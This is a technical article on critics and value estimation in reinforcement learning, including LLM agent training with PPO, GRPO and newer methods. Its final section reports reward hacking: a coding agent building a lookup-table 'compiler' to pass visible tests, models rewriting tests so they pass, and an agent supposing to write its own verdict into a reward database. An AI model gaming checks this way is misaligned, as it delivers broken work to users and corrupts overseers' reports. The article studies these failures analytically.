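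Runs with impossible value estimates usually played poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the ranking of actions was preserved. The best configuration used ordinary Q-learning with ten-step targets, even though Q-learning was the least stable of the four update rules.

Later experiments on robot tasks produced worse cases, such as the runaway estimates in the humanoid maze and the numerical breakdown on the can-moving task.

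### What target networks and normalisation stabilise

DQN computes its targets with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the targets still while the critic learns. An update at a state therefore no longer raises the target for the next update at that state.

In the two-state example, this slows the growth but does not prevent it. Suppose the data contains only the transition from A, and the copy changes every 100 updates. Over each 100 updates, w moves almost all the way to 2γ = 1.98 times its old value, and the copy is then set to the new value. After 1,000 updates, w has grown about 930-fold, compared with a factor of about 10⁴⁰ without the copy.

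*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proved convergence for several linear algorithms that otherwise diverge, but the proofs also needed ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the example, adding a penalty of w² to the squared error means that w is multiplied by 0.99 each period instead of 1.98, so it slowly shrinks. The penalty also biases the estimate. For a state whose return is always 1, it would lower the estimate to 0.5.

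*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that DQN converges because of design features such as the target network and the replay buffer, but the proofs it cites cover only linear critics or training that refits the whole network in batches.

Normalisation works on the features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer from which it computes the value. LayerNorm, a common form, rescales a layer's activations for each input so that their average and spread are fixed. The example grows because B's feature is twice as large as A's. If both had the size 1, an update at A would multiply w by 1 + α(γ − 1) = 0.999, and w would shrink. (With only one feature the critic could then no longer tell A from B, but a real network has hundreds, and they can still differ in direction.)

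Equal sizes are not enough when many transitions interact, so the convergence proof by Gallici and colleagues combines LayerNorm with a penalty on the weights. The proof requires neither a target network nor a replay buffer. Their algorithm, PQN, gathers fresh data from many copies of the environment at once. It converged on Leemon Baird's classic example of divergence, where versions without normalisation failed, and it trained up to 50 times faster than DQN. But they point out that the value estimates can still be wrong after the weights converge.

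Some algorithms address instability by changing the update. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the most important solutions for evaluating a policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had mostly not extended such methods to neural networks and that practitioners rarely used them.

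### Values that describe an earlier policy

A stable critic can still be out of date. Suppose the software agent initially recovers from a failed integration test in 30 percent of runs, and the critic correctly learns a value of 0.3. After more training, the agent recovers in 80 percent of runs, so the old estimate is now 0.5 too low. The critic will gradually correct it as it learns from new outcomes.

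If the agent keeps improving, the estimate stays below the true value. With α = 0.1 and a true value that rises by 0.005 with each outcome, the gap settles at about 0.045. This is harmless if the gap is the same for every option, since their ranking does not change.

Out-of-date value estimates matter more for actions the agent has stopped trying, since new runs don't test their values. For example, a code rewrite that succeeded 10 percent of the time early in training might now succeed 80 percent of the time because the agent has become a better programmer, but the critic still has the old value.

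The type of target determines how well old data can be reused. A one-step target depends on what the current policy would do in the next state, so the critic can recompute it when the policy changes. A Monte Carlo return from an old run always reflects the policy that produced it. Training only on fresh runs avoids this problem, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that on-policy learning lets the values and the policy become consistent as both improve. However, each run can then be used for only a few updates.

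### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A critic has to fit a series of changing targets, which can gradually make its network less able to fit new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. One cause is dormant units. Many networks use units that output 0 whenever their input is negative, and training does not change a unit's incoming weights while its output is 0. If a shift in training makes a unit's input negative for every state, the unit may never become active again.

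Moving targets can damage a network even outside reinforcement learning, where there is no policy, exploration or bootstrapping. In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify images from a standard dataset and periodically shuffled the labels assigned to the classes. The network recovered poorly after each shuffle, more of its units became dormant, and its features collapsed onto fewer independent directions.

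Resetting part of a network restores some of its lost ability to learn. Nikishin and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can overfit their earliest experience and then learn badly from later experience. They periodically reinitialised the last layers but kept the replay buffer, so the network could relearn from everything collected so far. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, instead continually reinitialised a small fraction of the least-used units, which avoids losing most of the network's knowledge at once.

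A reset does not prevent divergence. In the two-state example, w would start growing again from its new value. A reset also makes the critic temporarily worse, and recovery depends on stored data that is still relevant.

### Features that change their meaning

The final layer of a critic multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature is 1 for well-structured code and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 0.5. Training the earlier layers on new targets may change this feature so that it is also 1 for long files. The estimate for every long, poorly structured file then rises by 0.5, although the weight is the same and there is no evidence from outcomes that long files are better.

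Outcomes will correct the error if the agent often writes long files, but it can persist in states the agent rarely visits. The shift also complicates Herd's hope that engineers could read and edit a critic, because an edited weight has the intended effect only while the feature it applies to keeps its meaning.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues analyse a related problem, in which the features stay put but the best weights move as the targets change. Some combinations of features vary a lot between states and others hardly at all. Gradient training learns slowly along a combination with little variance. If the best weight moves at a constant speed c, their equation implies that the learned weight trails it by

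c / (2s)

where s is the variance in that direction. With a total variance of 2 split evenly over two directions, both weights trail by 0.5c. If the split is 1.9 and 0.1, one trails by 0.26c and the other by 5c.

This is the argument for isotropic features, which have the same variance in every direction. The method also pushes the features toward a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which makes extreme values rare. To do this, it projects them onto random directions and penalises departures from a Gaussian along each one.

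Adding the penalty to PQN increased the area under the learning curve on 51 of 57 Atari games. The median improvement was 138 percent and the mean was 889 percent. The median is the better guide because a mean that far above it must come from very large relative gains on some games, although Saheb Pasand and colleagues say that outliers do not drive the gains. Equalising the variance alone helped less than the full method.

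The gains were smaller with PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains on fresh data. The paper attributes this partly to PQN's reliance on replayed experience, but Gallici and colleagues designed PQN to work without a replay buffer. PQN's greater dependence on bootstrapped targets is a more likely reason. The theory assumes that the variance of the features stays constant, so it does not cover features whose meaning changes. Better scores and fewer dormant units do not show that the value estimates became more accurate.

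Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, try to make the targets move less. A change in the estimate for a state 32 steps ahead affects the current target 21 times less with γ = 0.9 than with γ = 0.99. They therefore train four critics with discount factors from 0.75 to 0.99. Each passes its features to the next, but training the long-horizon critics does not change the features of the short-horizon ones. The agent chooses actions using only the critic with γ = 0.99, so its goal does not change.

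In all 64 paired runs, the targets of the three helper critics drifted less than they did when all four critics used γ = 0.99. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, which does not concern the critic that chooses the actions. The game scores are more informative. The method did better than a single PQN critic on 40 of 57 Atari games. Setting all four discount factors to 0.99 reduced the average score over training from about 0.40 to 0.33, where 1 is human level. Four critics have far more parameters than one, but a single critic of the same total size also did worse than the four together.

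On simulated walking and running tasks, the four-critic method trailed during the first half of training but finished ahead. Che and colleagues suggest that the helper features take time to become useful.

### Predicting a range instead of a number

Critics usually learn by regression, minimising the squared difference between estimate and target. An error of 1,000 produces a gradient at the output 1,000 times as large as an error of 1 does, so a few extreme targets can disrupt the whole network.

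In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) train the critic as a classifier instead. They divide the possible returns into intervals, and the network gives each interval a probability. The value estimate is the average of the interval centres, weighted by these probabilities. In training, the network learns to match a narrow bell curve over the intervals nearest to the target return. However wrong the estimate is, the gradient with respect to each interval's score stays between −1 and 1. They reported better results on Atari games, robot manipulation, chess without search and the word game Wordle, and attributed them partly to greater tolerance of noisy and shifting targets.

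Classification limits the size of the updates and the range of the estimates, but it does not ensure that the targets are correct. If the intervals had covered −100 to 100, none of the runs by van Hasselt and colleagues could have counted as soft-diverging, but an estimate could still have risen to 100 and stayed there.

### When learning continues but outcomes become rare

Suppose the company releases the software agent and keeps training it on its own runs. Before the release, testers tried every program. After the release, only one program in 500 gets a reliable verdict, but the critic still bootstraps at every step of every run.

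Missing verdicts can cause the same instability as data from another policy. In a version of the two-state example where B ends the run with a verdict of 0, an update on that verdict multiplies w by 0.6. If the critic learns from one verdict for every five moves from A to B, w shrinks, but with one for every six it grows. This growth happens even though every transition comes from the current policy, because the updates that shrink w are too rare. Normalising the features would stop the growth, but with γ = 1, w would then not change between verdicts, even if it was wrong.

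Slow drift is also harder to correct when outcomes are rarely observed. Suppose changes in the features push an estimate up by 0.0001 per run, and each observed outcome removes a tenth of the error. The error levels off at 0.001 if an outcome is observed after every run, but reaches 0.5 if one is observed every 500 runs, which makes a predicted chance of success nearly useless. Drift that changes direction would partly cancel, but the training loss would not show whether the drift was steady or changing direction.

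Freezing the critic stops it from drifting, but its values go out of date if the policy continues to learn. If both are frozen, the values go out of date only when the outside world changes, for example through new libraries or different users. A compromise is to tie the number of updates to the number of verdicts, so that the agent learns more slowly when there are fewer verdicts. Resetting the critic becomes risky at this stage, because it would have to relearn its values from the few new verdicts and from stored runs by an agent that has since changed.

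## Value estimators in the training of language-model agents

A language model writes one token at a time, and its state is all the text so far: the request, what it has written and what its tools have returned. If each of the software agent's 200 steps takes 500 tokens, a run contains 100,000 choices and one reward. In the early 2020s, published training methods usually included a critic to spread that reward over the choices. Many later methods have no critic, and several papers from 2026 describe attempts to bring it back.

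### How PPO credits single tokens

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, trains a critic alongside the policy. For language models, the critic is typically a copy of the model with a "value head" in place of the layer that scores possible next tokens. The critic outputs a value estimate after every token.

PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the critic's prediction errors from that token onward, weighting the error k tokens later by (γλ)ᵏ. With γ = λ = 1, this sum equals the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the token. A lower λ gives more weight to the critic's next few estimates. PPO also limits how far each update changes a token's probability. With the common clipping range of 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10, raising its probability beyond 0.12 doesn't improve the objective further.

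Single tokens are often too small a unit for training an agent, because the environment responds only to complete actions, such as commands. Some methods therefore compute one advantage per action and assign it to all of that action's tokens.

With a critic the same size as the policy, PPO needs 80 percent more computation than the same training without one. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts ten units of computation per token for the policy (two to generate the token, two to record its probability and six to train on it) and eight more for the critic.

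### What a group average leaves out

DeepSeek researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. It replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same request. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and every token in the answer receives that same advantage.

Suppose the software agent attempts the same program four times, and two of the programs work. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Every token in the two successful runs gets +0.5, and every token in the two failed runs gets −0.5. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would turn these into +1 and −1.) The table sets these advantages beside the true chance of success before and after some of the actions:

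| Run | Action | GRPO advantage | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (works) | Writes a test that exposes a serious bug | +0.5 | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| 2 (works) | Breaks the login page | +0.5 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| 2 (works) | Repairs the login page | +0.5 | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| 3 (fails) | Writes the same test as run 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| 3 (fails) | Deletes a configuration file | −0.5 | 0.8 → 0.1 |
| 4 (fails) | Chooses an unsuitable database | −0.5 | 0.5 → 0.1 |

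GRPO gives as much credit for breaking the login page as for repairing it. The update from run 1 makes the useful test more likely and the update from run 3 makes it less likely, so the two roughly cancel. A perfect critic would provide the numbers in the last column, and PPO could then credit each action separately.

GRPO can still learn that the test is useful, given enough runs. Runs that contain the test succeed 80 percent of the time, so against a baseline of 0.5 the test's advantage averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, which is correct. But the advantage in individual runs has a standard deviation of 0.4, while a perfect critic would assign +0.3 every time. A critic's main benefit is therefore less noise, which matters most when runs are long and expensive.

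The group average is also a rough estimate of how hard the task is. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that increasing the group from 8 to 16 answers lowers the standard error of this baseline only from 0.19 to 0.13 for a task with an even chance of success. With a fixed batch size, the larger group also halves the number of different tasks in the batch. If all the answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When an agent solves a task 10 percent of the time, all the attempts fail in 66 percent of groups of four. Training also has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

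### An early test of critics on reasoning steps

In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the accuracy of PPO's critics on maths problems. They had the model complete each partial solution several times and used the average result as a Monte Carlo estimate of its value. The critics often estimated these values poorly, and they were barely better than random guessing at comparing alternative next steps.

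VinePPO therefore drops the critic and uses the Monte Carlo values for training. These values are unbiased but require generating far more text. Shan and colleagues estimate that generating four continuations from every segment of about 120 tokens would raise total computation to almost eight times that of GRPO.

### Ranking actions far from the outcome

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics have the same weakness in agent tasks. They used ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores through text commands, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They sampled several candidate actions from the same point in a run, continued the run several times from each action, and checked how often PPO's critic ranked two actions in the same order as their average returns.

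Liu and colleagues also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's estimates account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic does no better than a constant. They divided the points into thirds by the number of steps remaining. On both benchmarks, explained variance and ranking accuracy fell with distance from the outcome. In the most distant third, ranking accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They plot these results without giving exact figures. During training, the ranking improved overall but unevenly, while the critic's loss fell and then rose.

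Some of the decline in ranking accuracy may come from the test. Early actions often change the chance of success only slightly, which is hard to detect reliably from a few continuations. With eight continuations each, comparing averages would correctly rank two actions with success rates of 55 and 45 percent only about two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear to make many mistakes. The fall in explained variance is also partly expected, because the outcome is less certain early in a run.

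Shan and colleagues ran a similar test on maths problems, with 32 continuations per candidate. An ordinary critic did only a little better than guessing. It picked the better of two candidate segments 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and the best of eight 20 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

### Value flattening

A critic can also miss the point where an answer goes wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems and stopped 64 of its answers at 19 points each. The model continued from each point at least 128 times, and up to 256 times where the success rate remained uncertain. The measured success rate often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimate barely changed or moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues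 call this value flattening.

They found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate.

When γ = λ = 1, a critic that predicts the same value at every token in an answer gives all those tokens the same advantage. GRPO also does this, without the extra computation of a critic.

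Li and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that every token in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. The average squared error over the answer can then be written as

(average estimate − R)² + variance of the estimates within the answer

The second term penalises the critic whenever its estimate changes during an answer, even if the change is correct.

This penalty alone doesn't make a flat critic the best one. In the earlier example, the software agent's 0.6 chance of success becomes 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, at a test halfway through the run. A critic that outputs the correct values has an average squared error of 0.195, compared with 0.24 for one that always outputs 0.6, because the first term falls by 0.0675 while the variance term adds only 0.0225. The penalty can therefore do lasting harm only if something else stops the critic from learning to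 distinguish the two cases.

The second proposed cause could do that. Neighbouring states differ by only one token, so the critic represents them in nearly the same way, and training on one changes the estimates for the others. Li and colleagues found that gradients were closely aligned for nearby tokens and less aligned for tokens further apart. Training on every token therefore repeats almost the same update many times.

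Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each answer, at 30, 60 and 90 percent of its length, with a fourth at 95 percent for long answers. The critic still produces an estimate after every token. This lowered its squared error by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the three points. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
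| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

One of their control experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When they chose the three points at random, the smaller model's accuracy was 36.6 percent, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points also limit the variance penalty to three estimates, and they are seldom close together in a long answer, so both proposed causes predict a clear improvement. The fixed positions evidently matter for some other reason. They may help by covering the end of the answer, since removing the extra point at 95 percent raised the rate of repetitive text from 1 to 18 percent, although accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

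SP³O adds almost no overhead to PPO, but it still requires running and training a critic. The smaller model also gave longer answers when trained with SP³O than with PPO. Li and colleagues did not compare SP³O with GRPO at equal computation.

### When a critic lowers accuracy

*LightningRL* (2026) reports that adding a value model reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 90.3 to 80.7 percent. The researchers suspect that the value model's errors changed the sign of some advantages, so that training discouraged good tokens and encouraged bad ones, but they did not test this.

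Whether this can happen depends on the settings. If the reward is 0 or 1, γ = λ = 1 and the critic's output stays between 0 and 1, a correct answer never gets a negative advantage and a wrong answer never gets a positive one. An unrestricted value head can break this rule, since an estimate of 1.2 gives a correct answer an advantage of −0.2. With a lower λ, a mistaken drop in the estimate can also give a good token a negative advantage. The researchers could have tested the suspicion by comparing the signs with those of advantages computed from Monte Carlo values.

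### Pretraining the critic and adjusting λ to length

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance introduced VC-PPO in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. The method is meant to improve the critic at the start of training on long chains of reasoning. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which is unreliable on unfinished answers. VC-PPO first trains the critic on the outcomes of a fixed policy, and only then begins to update the policy.

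It also uses λ = 1 for the critic's training targets. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the final reward has a weight of 0.6 percent at a token 100 places earlier, and almost none at 1,000. The critic then learns about early tokens mostly from its own later estimates, whose errors can add up over a long answer. The policy can still use a lower λ to reduce noise.

VAPO, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, adjusts the policy's λ to the length L of the answer:

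λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × L)

VAPO adjusts λ to the length of the answer, so that the prediction errors that matter most for a token lie within the next 5 percent of the answer. λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and about 0.998 for an 8,192-token answer. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60 percent with VAPO and 50 percent with DAPO, a critic-free method based on GRPO. VAPO scored 11 percent without value pretraining and 45 percent without the length adjustment.

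A poorly prepared critic was therefore much worse than none. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the benefit of a good critic, because VAPO also makes other changes, such as extra training to imitate correct answers. The two methods also weren't compared at equal computation, since every VAPO step includes the additional computation for a critic.

The best λ is still uncertain. Even with VAPO's adjustment, the final reward has a weight of only about two in a billion at the first token, so the early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments but also tried 0.99989 on one set of reasoning tasks, which gives the final reward a weight of about 40 percent at the first of 8,192 tokens. The results were clearly better than with λ = 1. They averaged only two runs, but the result suggests that experiments comparing 0.95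 with 1 can miss the best setting.

### Critics that reason before they score

Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation to estimate some values, because it produces each estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. They cite a theoretical result that such a network can't compute the values of some decision problems, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A network that writes out intermediate steps does not have this limit. The theorem concerns worst cases, though. The number of steps needed may also grow with the size of the problem, and their critic can write at most 1,024 tokens.

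Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, repeating each setup ten times. Among ordinary critics, which did not reason first, larger ones were not reliably more accurate, and results varied greatly between repetitions. Critics that reasoned before predicting had lower errors at every size, became more accurate with size, and varied less between repetitions.

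In their method, GenAC, the critic reads a partial solution, writes an assessment and gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate. The critic first imitates assessments written by GPT-5, then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (outcome − predicted value)²

GPT-5 itself was a poor critic. With the same prompt, its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. A strong model can judge whether a step is correct, but it has no information about how often a particular weaker model recovers from a mistake. The trained critic also ranked steps better than an ordinary critic, picking the best of two 71 percent of the time and the best of eight 33 percent of the time.

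Much of this improvement disappeared in the final results. After 200 training steps, the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was:

| Method | Estimated total computation (GRPO = 1) | Accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 50.0% | 3 |
| VC-PPO | 2.1 | 50.9% | 3 |
| GenAC | 4.5 | 51.9% | 1 |

GenAC's single run was only 0.7 points above the best VC-PPO run. Shan and colleagues report that GenAC's lead grew as the other methods levelled off, which would favour it in longer training. But they compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, so they did not test GRPO with 4.5 times the computation, for example by using larger groups. They calculate that scoring fewer segments, or training the critic on only some of its assessments, would reduce GenAC's computation considerably, but they did not test how either change would affect accuracy.

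### Giving the critic information the policy lacks

A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues, for example, gave their critic the solved Sudoku grid. The software agent's critic might be given a reference version of the program. The extra information doesn't bias training at λ = 1 as long as it doesn't depend on the token being credited. A reference program meets this condition, but the users' verdict on the current run doesn't, because it depends on what the agent wrote.

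When a task has no reference solution, the critic can use the other answers in the group. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs, Venkatraman and colleagues showed the critic three other answers to the same question and their rewards. This critic did better than the group average, which did slightly better than an ordinary critic.

They also developed a method called TETHER for critics that start out poor. It uses the baseline

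(1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρ × critic's estimate

and subtracts it from the reward. In the group of four, the other answers have an average reward of ⅓ for each successful run. If the critic's estimate at some token is 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the baseline is 0.57 and the advantage is 0.43. Training starts at ρ = 0, and after each batch the method moves ρ toward the value that best predicted the rewards. The current batch does not affect its own ρ, because that would bias the update.

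TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four groups of tasks. It beat the group average on two of them, matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku, although ρ rose highest there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic does the most harm early in training, and that this slows later progress.

Running and training the critic took two extra machines with eight GPUs each, so the runs with a critic used four to six machines, while those with the group average used two to four. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of generated answers but not the computation. They compared the ordinary and privileged critics at equal computation, and the privileged critic's extra information helped on every task.

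### Simulated rollouts by a simpler player

If the environment is a fast simulator, random play can replace a trained critic. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that play games such as 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles, and Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into place. Its language model with 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 6 seconds per move, so estimating the value of a single state would take 50 to 100 minutes if the model played ten continuations of 100 moves each, one after another.

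ProAct's "MC-Critic" instead lets a simple program play random moves from the state and averages the discounted rewards. This takes little computation and needs no second network, and averaging many games makes the estimate steady. But it estimates the value of random play, not of the agent's own policy. The estimate may still be useful in 2048, where random moves keep scoring points and a crowded board tends to end the game sooner. It would be almost useless for the software agent, because random edits would ruin a half-finished program whether it was good or bad.

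Yu and colleagues report that their trained model beats all the open models they compared it with and rivals leading closed ones. Because the model also learned to imitate reasoning based on a search of possible moves in an earlier training stage, this result doesn't show how much the critic contributed. It also doesn't show how a critic-free method would do with the same computation.

### Using a success prediction only when it is reliable

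Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, adds a second output to PPO's critic that predicts the probability p of completing the task. An action gets positive credit when p rises and negative credit when it falls, and later changes count progressively less. SCALE multiplies this credit by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, then adds it to PPO's usual advantage.

The weight is the product of two scores. The first is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error of the critic's predictions p to that of a constant prediction equal to the batch's success rate. The second is explained variance. Suppose half the runs in a batch succeed, so a constant prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. If the critic's error is 0.15, the first score is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4. The second score is also 0.4 if the critic's predictions are right on average, so the weight is 0.16.

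The two scores differ only when the predictions are too high or too low on average, so multiplying them mostly just squares a single measure of accuracy, which makes the weighting more cautious. Because the weight is the same for every action in a batch, it cannot specifically reduce the credit for early actions, where Liu and colleagues had found critics to be least reliable.

Even so, the method did well, as the success rates show:

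| Task and model size | PPO | GRPO | BEACON | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 72.8% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 80.4% | 77.6% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 51.5% | 56.8% | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 68.7% | 66.1% | 79.7% | 83.8% |

BEACON uses milestones within a task to assign credit, without a critic. It scores 2 to 4.1 points below SCALE, so a critic-free method can close most of the gap between GRPO and SCALE, at least on tasks with usable milestones.

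The methods learned from the same number of runs, and SCALE took about as long per training step as GRPO on two further benchmarks. This comparison is closer to equal compute than those for the other repairs, although Liu and colleagues did not fix the total computation in advance.

Liu and colleagues also tested SCALE with parts removed on those two benchmarks, which test the use of software tools. PPO alone scored 36.3 and 26.7 percent, SCALE without the success credit scored 46.3 and 44.0 percent, and the full method scored 51.8 and 49.1 percent. Most of the gain over PPO therefore did not depend on the success credit, presumably because learning to predict success improves the network that the two outputs share. The reliability weight added 3 to 4 points. Liu and colleagues claim that SCALE also ranks actions better, but they report only the new critic's explained variance and training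 loss, not its results on their ranking test.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published papers describing their use of critics when training language models on human preferences with PPO. These include OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT and Meta's on Llama 2.

DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 (2025) describes training with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic. Venkatraman and colleagues say that DeepSeek compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 for long answers, leaving out the values just below 1 where they found an improvement.

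Moonshot AI also trained Kimi k1.5 without a critic, and its 2025 report gives a reason besides efficiency. An accurate critic would penalise a wrong step even if the model later corrected it, but the developers wanted the model to explore wrong steps and learn to recover from them. In the group of four, this reasoning would support giving the whole of run 2 a positive advantage. It is weaker if the critic also gives large credit for the repair, as in the table, although the model would still learn to avoid the original mistake.

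Each of these documents covers only the models it names, so a paper from 2022 doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its current models. Research by a company's employees doesn't necessarily show how that company trains its models either. Venkatraman and colleagues work at Mistral AI, for example, but their paper describes experiments on small Qwen models and not how Mistral trains the models it releases.

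## How an accurate value estimator can serve the wrong goal

Better training makes a critic better at predicting the reward, whatever the reward measures. When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, the critic estimates the policy's chance of earning the 1. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on critics for language models, also notes this. The software agent's chance of earning the 1 equals its chance of writing a program that works for its users, but only if the reward is reliably 1 for such programs and 0 for all others.

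The company might replace the users' verdict with a test suite, and the agent might then write programs that pass the tests and fail the users. Or the company might keep the users' verdict, but if every program that users accepted in training also passed its tests, the critic may have learned to value passing tests. Or the agent might find the database where the company stores verdicts and enter a 1 itself. The program fails its users in all three cases, but the numbers look different:

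| What went wrong | Recorded reward | Critic's estimate just before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tests replaced the users' verdict | 1 | Near 1, correct |
| The critic learned to value passing tests | 0 | Near 1, wrong |
| The agent entered its own verdict | 1 | Near 1, correct |

Comparing estimates with rewards would expose only the case in which the critic learned the wrong thing.

### When the reward leaves out part of the goal

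Skalse and colleagues published a formal definition of reward hacking in 2022, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates. It compares the average reward that a policy earns under the proxy with the average it would earn under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and worsens the result. Whether a reward is hackable under this definition depends on which policies are available. A test suite may be a safe reward for an agent that can only write genuine solutions, but a hackable one for an agent that can recognise the tests.

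Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a clear example when a coding agent had to build a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answer. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
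| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The search procedure that managed the attempts kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Zhao and colleagues trained no models, and the search compared actual test scores rather than a learned critic's estimates, so there was no estimation error to exploit. A critic that predicted the visible score perfectly would have led to the same choice.

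The benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden test scores, which doesn't represent the typical run, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

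Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too broad. In one database program, the agent wrote a separate handler for each type of query. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the handlers could not share information. They report that this was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare. Adding feature combinations to the visible tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task, so part of the gap is due to ordinary difficulty.

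Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that stronger models generally cheat more. That benchmark uses tasks that no honest program can pass, so every pass involves cheating. The findings may differ because skill reduces accidental bugs but also helps a model find exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

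*SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long software tasks and found attempts to cheat on 15 of them. None of the attempts earned any reward, but they used only 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, so an agent may lose little by trying.

### What training does with such a reward

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how training spreads this behaviour. Its models had to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each model received one file for its answer and another containing the test, and could edit both. The training reward depended on whether the test passed, with a small component for formatting. The researchers separately checked whether the expression was right, but never used that check in training.

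Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then had models imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 190 of these solutions cheated, but a common quality filter had kept them because they passed the test. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96.3 percent of problems, almost always by rewriting the test so that it passed. Correct answers became rarer as cheating spread. However, one 8-billion-parameter model hardly ever cheated, even after the same preparation.

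In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted 69.5 percent of a model's answers before training and 99.4 percent afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Each run used only 320 sampled answers, but five repetitions showed the same pattern. Before training, about 39 percent of the model's answers were already wrong but accepted, so the experiment shows how quickly training can amplify cheating but doesn't show how cheating begins.

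Both experiments used GRPO, which has no critic, but an accurate critic would not have revealed the problem. In the second experiment, its average estimate would have risen from about 0.70 to 0.99 while the answers got worse.

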